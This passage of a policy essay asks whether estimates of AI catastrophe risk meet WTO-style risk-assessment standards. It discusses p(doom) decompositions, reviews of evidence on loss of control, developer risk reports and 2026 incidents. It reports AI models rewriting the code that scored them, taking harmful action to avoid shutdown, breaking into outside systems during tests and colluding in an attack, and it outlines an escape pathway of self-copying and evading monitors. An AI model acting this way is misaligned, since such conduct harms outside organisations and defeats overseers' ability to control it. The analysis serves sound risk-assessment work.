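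The table also shows that evidence would help most on the third and fifth steps, where the sceptic and the pessimist are furthest apart. The third step is about how hard it is to build safe systems, and the fifth is about whether people could stop dangerous ones in time. If the sceptic accepted the pessimist's figures for these two steps alone, the sceptic's total would rise from 0.086% to 3.7%. Evidence about incentives to build advanced AI would matter far less.

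In 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the inputs can produce that increase. If each of the first five inputs rises by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 80% becomes 92%, the overall estimate doubles to about 10.3%. Few people could say whether 40% or 46% better describes their view of how hard it is to build safe AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead if people forget that each probability depends on the earlier steps. Serious damage is more likely in a world where safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones and companies have strong incentives to build advanced AI anyway. An assessor who estimated the probability of that damage without assuming the earlier steps would get a total that was too low. Carlsmith's total covers only one pathway, so it leaves out, for example, people who deliberately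 use AI to make a biological weapon.

The same method can make catastrophe look likely if it is applied to the steps needed for survival. The concerned participants in the 2023 debate summarized their view partly by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If it requires five things, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Anyone who offers such a calculation should explain why catastrophe, or survival, depends on every step listed.

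Uncertain inputs cause another difficulty. Suppose a calculation multiplies the probabilities of two independent steps, and someone thinks each probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average of the four possible products is about 6.5%, but three of the four are 0.5% or less. Bates argues for this reason in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that an average misleads when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to report the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

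Dividing an estimate into steps does not by itself provide evidence for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four factors and assigns them rough guesses chosen to reproduce well-known estimates, from 0% to almost 100%. Carlsmith argues at length for his figure at each step, which makes his figures more useful, but they are still one person's judgments.

### Whether such estimates can guide policy

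Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to work from. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which has no precedent in human history, because they have observed thousands of smaller impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory connects today's AI to human extinction. In their view, this leaves only personal judgments, which differ by orders of magnitude.

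Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record does not solve the problem, because someone who predicts elections well may not predict extinction well. They also argue that records are a very poor measure of how well people judge rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and reports it, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first would score better.

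That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If they answered the same questions, chance would affect both scores similarly, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Testing whether people exaggerate small risks is therefore possible, but it would take a lot of work. It is harder to answer the objection that skill at forecasting other questions may not carry over to AI extinction.

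Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also penalise forecasters infinitely for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so overestimating is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons the estimates might be too low only in a note, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof.

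Their strongest point is that a government that restricts AI must justify the restriction to the people it burdens, and "experts said 5%" is not a justification. But this is an argument for publishing the evidence behind an estimate, and they accept that a better-supported estimate could be useful. The wide disagreement among experts is a weaker objection, because WTO law allows a government to rely on a respectable minority view. Narayanan also co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which is consistent with the 2024 essay's acceptance of forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

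One reply is that people often have to use judgment when they have no record of past cases. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a federal terrorism insurance programme that asks American insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The paper proposes that one team should write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters should estimate their probability and cost.

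The example supports only part of this proposal. The programme specifies the bomb, the street corner and the wind, and asks insurers what the damage would cost, but not how likely the attack is, which is the harder question for AI. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that analysts cannot list every way AI might cause a disaster, so even a careful set of scenarios may miss the one that happens.

Another reply is that a government that refuses to estimate a risk must still decide what to do about it. AI Impacts argues that when a government chooses whether to rush a technology or regulate it, it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. If so, it is better to use the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, adds in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts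 think about existential risks* that recorded forecasts let people see how beliefs about these risks change over time.

This reply is right about decisions, but it does not show that a survey median is a good guide to them. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough and recommends more analysis rather than acting on the exact figures. But Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, a conclusion that requires comparing how likely extinction is with and without the restriction.

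The UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The sceptics in the 2023 debate put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.12% by 2100, which averages about 1 in 64,000 a year, still above the minimum. Both groups' estimates are therefore high enough for AI catastrophe to be included, but the two-year limit could exclude it.

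The disagreement therefore matters for some decisions but not others. The concerned group's final estimate was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%, but a cheap precaution that greatly reduced the risk could be worth taking at either estimate. A long halt to AI development would be much harder to justify at the lower one. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but they require a policy to be helpful even if the risk is negligible. That requirement would exclude most insurance, which is worth buying only because the risk is not negligible.

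Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could prepare without estimating likelihood. Officials would imagine many AI crises, such as a model that copies itself to rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether it would have the legal power to shut the computers down. They could then invest first in capabilities that help in many of the crises. The preparations would be useful, but counting crises this way gives a far-fetched one as much weight as a likely one. In the pilot, the team had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities.

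CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes keeping the probability estimate but reporting ignorance separately. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star, and that three other sides might have one. The evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6 for rolling a star (which CSET calls "Belief") but does not rule out a probability as high as 4/6 ("Plausibility"). A single figure between them would hide that you have not seen three of the sides. Someone assessing AI risk could likewise report both figures. Plausibility would often be far higher than Belief, which would show policymakers that research could still change the estimate a great deal.

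## Judging AI catastrophe arguments by the same requirements

Australia lost the salmon case because its officials had barely evaluated the likelihood of harm for many of the diseases. They needed to name the harm, evaluate its likelihood, and evaluate that likelihood again under each available precaution. No trade treaty requires this for AI, but the three requirements are a good way to find out how much an argument for restricting AI has established. An assessor who reported only that the probability of an AI catastrophe lay between almost zero and almost one would be honest about how little anyone knows, but would fall short in the same way Australia did.

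### Arguments from theory

The simplest argument is that catastrophe is possible because nobody can rule out that a future AI system will escape human control. That is true, but people could say the same about many new technologies. Like the Australian officials' "unknown chance" that imported fish would be infected, the argument fails because it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

Other people argue that catastrophe is close to certain if companies build very capable AI, so they do state a likelihood. Many rely on the theory of instrumental convergence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that gives this theory some support. The proof shows that for agents that learn from rewards, under most ways of assigning those rewards, the best strategy is to seek power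 by keeping many options open. An assessor would still need evidence that companies' training methods produce agents that behave like the ideal ones in the proof.

Uuk and colleagues also describe an argument by Dung with four premises: people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, they will build it, it will have goals its developers did not intend, and it will try to disempower humanity. For disempowerment to be 99% likely on this argument, the premises would need an average probability of about 99.75%, each assuming the earlier ones are true (0.9975⁴ ≈ 0.99), and evidence about the future rarely justifies that much confidence.

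Theoretical arguments of this kind meet the first requirement because they describe a harm and how it could happen. They could meet the second if their supporters rated the likelihood of each premise and gave reasons for the rating, as Carlsmith did. Without ratings, they mainly help an assessor decide which links to investigate.

### Averaged expert estimates

A survey average gives a likelihood, usually as a number, but nobody can check the reasoning behind it. A reader cannot tell from a median of 5% which pathway the experts had in mind or what evidence they relied on, and different experts may have been thinking of different pathways.

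A government that cited only a survey average would fail the test from Australia–Apples, which requires assessors to explain their judgments. It would do much better if it asked experts about each link in the causal chain separately and published their reasons with their ratings.

### Experiments on AI models

In their review, published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues looked for the experimental evidence that the theoretical arguments need. They examined 19 studies of whether AI models have eight properties that are important for loss of control according to threat models. Some studies covered more than one property, so they had 25 results to rate.

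Three authors rated each result independently and settled differences by majority vote. They asked whether the experiment measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the finding would hold outside the experiment. They answered each question "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". If any answer was "insufficient", they classed the result as speculative. Otherwise, depending on the direction of the result, they judged the property weakly plausible or implausible if most answers were "proceed with caution", and highly plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable".

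They then combined the results for each property and checked how far stricter or more lenient raters might have changed the outcome.

| Property | Results | Judgment | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without supervision) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
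| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that fits the training but not the intention) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score its work) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
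| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Twenty of the 25 results pointed towards a dangerous property and five pointed away. But none earned a "reasonable" rating for whether it would hold outside the experiment. The only result that qualified for a "highly" label was evidence against situational awareness.

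The studies of reward hacking and self-preservation illustrate what the ratings mean. Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks progressively easier to cheat at, and found that some models then rewrote the code that scored them, without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in invented crises where they faced shutdown. Some took harmful action, but the scenario left them no other way to preserve their goals, so they may have been treating the crisis as a puzzle to solve.

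Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They say this describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They decline to combine the eight judgments into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

This kind of review could help a government show that a risk is ascertainable. The experiments concern particular AI models and behaviours, so they are much more specific than the general claim that AI might escape control. But like Europe's early evidence on hormones, they may not represent the conditions people actually face. Uuk and colleagues describe a limit similar to the one on testing toxic substances on people, since no responsible researcher would let a model escape to find out whether it could.

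The review does not evaluate likelihood, and the label "weakly plausible" could not measure it. If better experiments proved that a model deceives its users, deception would become "highly plausible" whether it occurred in one conversation in a billion or one in ten.

Even as a summary of the evidence, the review is already dated, because it covers models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They recommend looking for more evidence instead of dismissing the risk or raising an alarm. That is close to the duty WTO members have when they adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7.

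### Developers' risk reports

AI companies publish the documents that most resemble a quarantine assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four threats from the company's own models. It rates the risks of sabotage by a model and of help with known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates automated research and development as "very low" and help with novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

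Anthropic traced eight pathways for sabotage, including one in which a model hides a flaw in computer code for a later model to exploit. It also compared how likely sabotage would be under different levels of human oversight, and the comparison is clearer than most in Australia's 1996 salmon report. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. If models routinely did such work with very little oversight, it would consider sabotage "highly plausible".

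The ratings are much less clear, because the summary gives no range or period for "low" or "very low". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another document because the summary had called a model's alignment risk "low" where the main text said "very low". Alignment risk is the danger from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Without a definition of either rating, a reader who noticed the mismatch could not have told how much it mattered.

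Two months later Anthropic did raise the rating to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed that AI agents had entered outside systems during tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company's individual claims still implied a "very low" risk, and that it raised the rating only out of caution.

That sounds like the mistake Australia made when it let unknowns replace an estimate, but doubt about an estimate can legitimately raise it. Suppose an assessor thinks the probability of a disaster is 0.01%, but sees a 1% chance that the whole analysis is wrong and the probability is really 10%. The overall probability is

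0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.11%.

If an embarrassing incident raises the chance of a faulty analysis to 5%, the overall probability rises to about 0.51%. Anthropic's reasoning could have this form, but readers would need the separate figures, or at least separate verbal estimates, to check it.

In an outside review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February rating for sabotage but thought several supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In a separate review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating of "very low".

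The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered contractors had used its models for eleven months without filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic then revised its February rating for known weapons of this kind as well, though not above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its earlier reasoning about the filters was correct, except that it wrongly assumed they were always on.

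Developers' reports therefore meet the first requirement and partly meet the other two. OpenAI has also committed to evaluating how likely severe harms are once its safeguards are in place. But a company has an interest in finding its products safe, and the reports are meant to justify releasing models. A government that wanted to ban those models would be in the same position as Europe in 1998, when Europe tried to defend its hormones ban with studies that had found the hormones safe. The government could still rely on a rating of "low" if it accepted less risk than the company did, as Australia did for several fish diseases in 1999.

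### Formal risk models and the EU Code of Practice

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors divide an accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine whether this method could work for AI. They treat a model's capabilities as a hazard, in the sense that the fruit fly is a hazard, and not as a risk in themselves.

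One method they describe starts with how often attacks of a given kind happen without AI. Experts then use a model's scores on standard tests to estimate how much AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. These factors multiply, so if AI increased each of the four by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

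Researchers have applied the method to cyberattacks. Another approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Assessors can include safeguards in the diagram and see how the result changes when one is missing. Of the five kinds of argument, formal models are therefore the best suited to all three requirements.

Their inputs are the weak point. Jackson and colleagues say that test scores can indicate whether a model has a capability but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to learn what attackers could do without it. Some modellers have tried asking AI models to stand in for the experts, which fills in missing numbers but adds no new evidence.

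Most models also assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely true. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, they fail together 1% of the time. If the same flaw defeats both, they fail together 10% of the time. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, and assessors have little data on any of them.

These difficulties matter in Europe because developers there are already supposed to produce such estimates. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, according to Uuk and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code asks companies that sign it for risk modelling, which traces how a hazard could lead to harm, and risk estimation, which evaluates how likely and severe that harm would be. OpenAI (2026) published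 a framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and similar laws.

The Code thus calls for something close to what the Appellate Body required in the salmon case. But it tells companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what the state of the art is. A company could comply with either a careful model or an unexplained rating of "low", and a regulator would struggle to object to the latter.

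### A biological attack with AI help

Applying the requirements to one pathway shows more clearly where evidence is lacking. In this pathway, someone without scientific training uses an AI model to help make a known disease into a weapon, and the attack kills more than a million people. The first row of the table gives the chance of at least one attempt in the next five years. Each later row gives the chance that the attempt gets past that step, given that it got past the earlier ones. The ratings are rough judgments that use the words and ranges of Australia's quarantine scale, where "moderate" means 30–70% and "very low" means 0.1–5%.

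| Step | Evidence | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to cause mass deaths with a disease | A few groups have tried, including Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in the 1990s | **Observed:** low to moderate | How many more would try if it looked easier |
| An AI model gives substantial help despite its safeguards | Anthropic's filters were off for some users for eleven months | **Inferred** from observed lapses: moderate to high | How often real attackers get past safeguards |
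| The help enables an untrained person to do the laboratory work | A trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect; developers rate later models as more capable | **Inferred:** very low to moderate | How much the models of late 2026 would help |
| The person obtains materials, makes enough of the agent and avoids arrest | Laboratory trials do not test this | **Unsupported:** no rating | Evidence from police and intelligence agencies |
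| The attack kills more than a million people | Tests of AI models do not address this | **Unsupported:** no rating | How the disease would spread and how health services would respond |

The best evidence concerns the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is much stronger evidence than a test of a model's biology knowledge, because the participants had to do the work themselves.

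The trial does not show that AI help has no effect. If AI help doubled the share of novices who finished, from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 people, divided evenly, would probably not find a significant difference. Models have also improved since the trial. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the company's risk threshold for known weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These thresholds concern what a model can do, so an assessor cannot infer how likely an attack is from the fact that a model has crossed one.

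If the last two steps could have any probability, the chance of the whole attack is anywhere between zero and 0.7 × 1 × 0.7, or 49%. The 49% is the upper limit set by the first three rows, not a serious estimate, and a government that stopped there would have shown only that the attack is possible. The trial is still valuable because a government could repeat it with newer models and narrow the range in the third row.

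### Loss of control

The loss-of-control experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed lacked realism, but unplanned incidents in 2026 provided more realistic evidence. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered the computer systems of outside organizations. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined an attack on one company.

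The next table shows a pathway from this sort of behaviour to a permanent loss of human control. Its ratings cover the next five years and use the same scale.

| Step | Evidence | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent acts outside the limits people set for it | The 2026 incidents | **Observed:** high | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| It persistently pursues a goal that its developers oppose | Some deception in artificial experiments; in the incidents, mostly reckless pursuit of assigned tasks | **Inferred:** very low to moderate | Whether such goals arise without prompting from researchers |
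| Its developers fail to notice in time | One incident went undetected for about three months | **Inferred** from an observed failure: low to high | How well monitoring catches a model that is hiding |
| It copies itself and obtains computing power elsewhere | Two studies with opposite results | **Inferred** from tests of separate tasks: very low to moderate | Whether a model could complete the whole sequence |
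| People permanently fail to stop it | The incidents do not bear on this | **Unsupported:** no rating | How quickly companies and governments could respond |

The first step has happened, so it is no longer theoretical. It is harder to judge whether the incidents support the second. According to METR, the OpenAI agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Anthropic (2026) found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to conceal what they did. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of the most troubling case. The model recognized that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment was real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

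This behaviour could do serious damage. But breaking rules to finish a task is different from aiming to avoid human control, and a government should not count evidence of the first as evidence of the second. Mowshowitz objects that the distinction may matter less than Anthropic thinks, since the OpenAI agents corrupted part of the company's training process, apparently without setting out to. He has a point, and because the table's pathway requires a persistent hostile goal, an assessor should also trace one in which the harm is a side effect.

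The evidence on detection is more worrying. According to the same letter, Anthropic's earliest incident was in April 2026, and the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the review found three break-ins. That is about one in 47,000, but as with New Zealand's apples, judging the risk also requires knowing the volume.

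These agents were not hiding, so their developers' failure to notice them is weak evidence about whether developers would notice one that was. But the failure does weaken a common argument for low ratings, that developers would have seen warning signs by now. In its review of Anthropic's report, METR relied partly on the absence of major incidents, and the first of Anthropic's incidents came soon afterwards.

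### Licensing, testing or a pause

The third requirement is the most useful for policy, because a government has to choose between restrictions. A complete assessment would estimate the likelihood of catastrophe under each serious option, such as licensing developers, requiring tests before release, or pausing the training of more capable models.

The arguments above differ greatly in how far they do this. A theoretical argument that advanced AI is almost certain to be fatal implies that a permanent ban would help more than licensing, but it gives no way to compare two milder measures. Uuk and colleagues examined what models can do and deliberately left out the safeguards around them. Saeri and colleagues asked about practical safeguards as a group, so their results cannot show the effect of each one. Anthropic compares high and low human oversight, but not the laws that might require it.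 Jackson and colleagues write that current methods cannot quantify how well safeguards work.

An assessor can make some progress by asking which links a measure affects. Licensing might keep dangerous models away from people who want to misuse them, but it would do nothing about models that users can download from countries without such a rule. Suppose 60% of the risk of a biological attack comes from models that a licence would cover, and licensing removes nine-tenths of that part. The remaining risk is

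0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46,

or 46% of the original. The government would not need to know the original risk to make this comparison, although it would need evidence for the 60% and the nine-tenths.

Mandatory testing could reveal a dangerous capability before release. But the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so a rule that required more testing without better isolation could increase the risk at the first step of the loss-of-control pathway. An assessor would have to weigh this added risk against the rule's benefits, just as quarantine officials would if infected fruit got out of an inspection station.

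The effect of a pause depends on what people do with the time. If AI carried a 1% risk of catastrophe every year from 2030, the risk over the ten years to the end of 2039 would be about 9.6%. A two-year pause that only delayed the danger would reduce this to about 7.7%. If researchers used those two years to halve the annual risk, the ten-year risk would fall to about 3.9%. Supporters of a pause therefore need evidence about how quickly safety research would progress and whether developers in other countries would stop too, because evidence that advanced AI is dangerous cannot settle either question.

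### Does the test suit an unprecedented harm?

Critics can fairly object that the salmon test suits harms with past cases to study, and AI catastrophe has none. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with new medicines. Regulators may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. An assessor cannot assign a probability to an AI disaster that nobody has imagined.

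The lack of a precedent for the final outcome is not decisive in itself. Officials estimated the chance of fire blight becoming established in Australia before it had done so, but they had data on several of the earlier steps. The AI pathways also begin with steps that researchers can study, but the evidence becomes thinner towards the end, where it matters most. Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators should not expect equally mature evidence for every type of risk, because a complicated danger may look less well supported than a simple one even if it is just as serious.

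That is a good reason to accept verbal ratings, wide ranges and indirect evidence for AI, all of which WTO law already allows, but a weaker reason to accept no evaluation at all. A government cannot choose a sensible precaution against a disaster that nobody has described, because it does not know which steps to interrupt. It can prepare for surprises in general, but it needs a more specific reason to ban a particular kind of model.

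The analogy is weaker when it comes to mistakes. One country may lose an industry if a tribunal wrongly rejects a quarantine rule, but there might be nobody left to correct the error if a government wrongly lets an AI system go ahead. Under the SPS Agreement, a government can respond to such stakes by accepting less risk. The agreement also sets no minimum size of risk, which helps people who fear a small chance of catastrophe. A government could reasonably refuse to accept a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to eight million expected deaths, but it would still need evidence for the 0.1% itself.

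Some engineers would also object to making the regulator prove anything. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear operators have had to present safety cases since 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers should learn from that tradition. If the law required AI developers to present a safety case, a developer who could not evaluate the risk would have to wait, whereas under the SPS model the uncertainty can defeat the restriction. The engineers' approach seems better for products that could cause a catastrophe, but it changes who must produce the assessment, not what the assessment must contain. A regulator would still have to decide whether a risk estimate of "very low" was justified and whether that was low enough.

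The most practical worry is that people who have to supply a rating will make one up. The review by Uuk and colleagues gives this worry some support, because stricter raters could have called agency "speculative" and more lenient ones "highly plausible" on the same evidence. Anthropic's "very low" rating also turned out to depend on mistaken beliefs about its own tests and filters.

Yet because Anthropic had committed to a rating and given reasons for it, the public could see that it had been wrong. METR's reviewers could dispute particular claims, and later events could contradict them. Nothing that happened in 2026 would have contradicted a statement that the risk was unknown. Invented ratings do the most harm when they are precise and unexplained, so assessors should be free to write "very low to moderate" and to leave a link unrated while they look for evidence. If a whole assessment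 depends on an unrated link, a provisional restriction is more honest than a permanent one.

### What a passing assessment would contain

An assessment that met all three requirements would start with a defined event. For biological weapons, that might be an attack before the end of 2031 that kills more than a million people and would have failed without help from AI. The last condition is needed because a restriction on AI can prevent only the part of the risk that AI adds.

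The assessment would then rate every link and explain each rating with evidence about current models. For the laboratory work, the assessors might estimate that of 1,000 untrained people who tried it, 5 to 40 would succeed with AI and 3 to 20 without it. These figures are invented, but researchers could produce real ones by repeating Hong and colleagues' trial on a larger scale. Where nobody has measured a link, the assessors could ask several experts for estimates, publish their reasons, and report how much the final result would change if the most pessimistic or most optimistic expert were right.

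The evidence should also cover how developers build a model. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases that rest mainly on finding no problems at release. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Someone assessing AI risk would likewise want to know what data and training methods a company chose, who could use the model internally, and whether its filters and monitoring were working.

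The assessors would repeat their estimate for each restriction the government was considering. Every detail of the chosen restriction would need a reason. For example, if a licensing rule applied only above a certain amount of computing power, the assessors would have to explain why the danger increased around that amount. Australia failed to give this kind of explanation for its 450-gram limit on salmon fillets. Ministers would decide separately how much risk to accept.

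Governments could probably produce an assessment of this quality for biological attacks sooner than for loss of control. They can repeat laboratory trials with each generation of models, and they already employ people who study terrorism and epidemics. For loss of control, researchers could test in sealed computer systems whether a model can complete the whole sequence of copying itself and obtaining resources, and how often monitors catch a model that has learned to hide. Neither experiment would show whether people could regain control of a much more capable system. Until someone finds a way to study that, a government that wants to act on this risk could adopt a restriction with a review date and fund research on the links it cannot yet rate.
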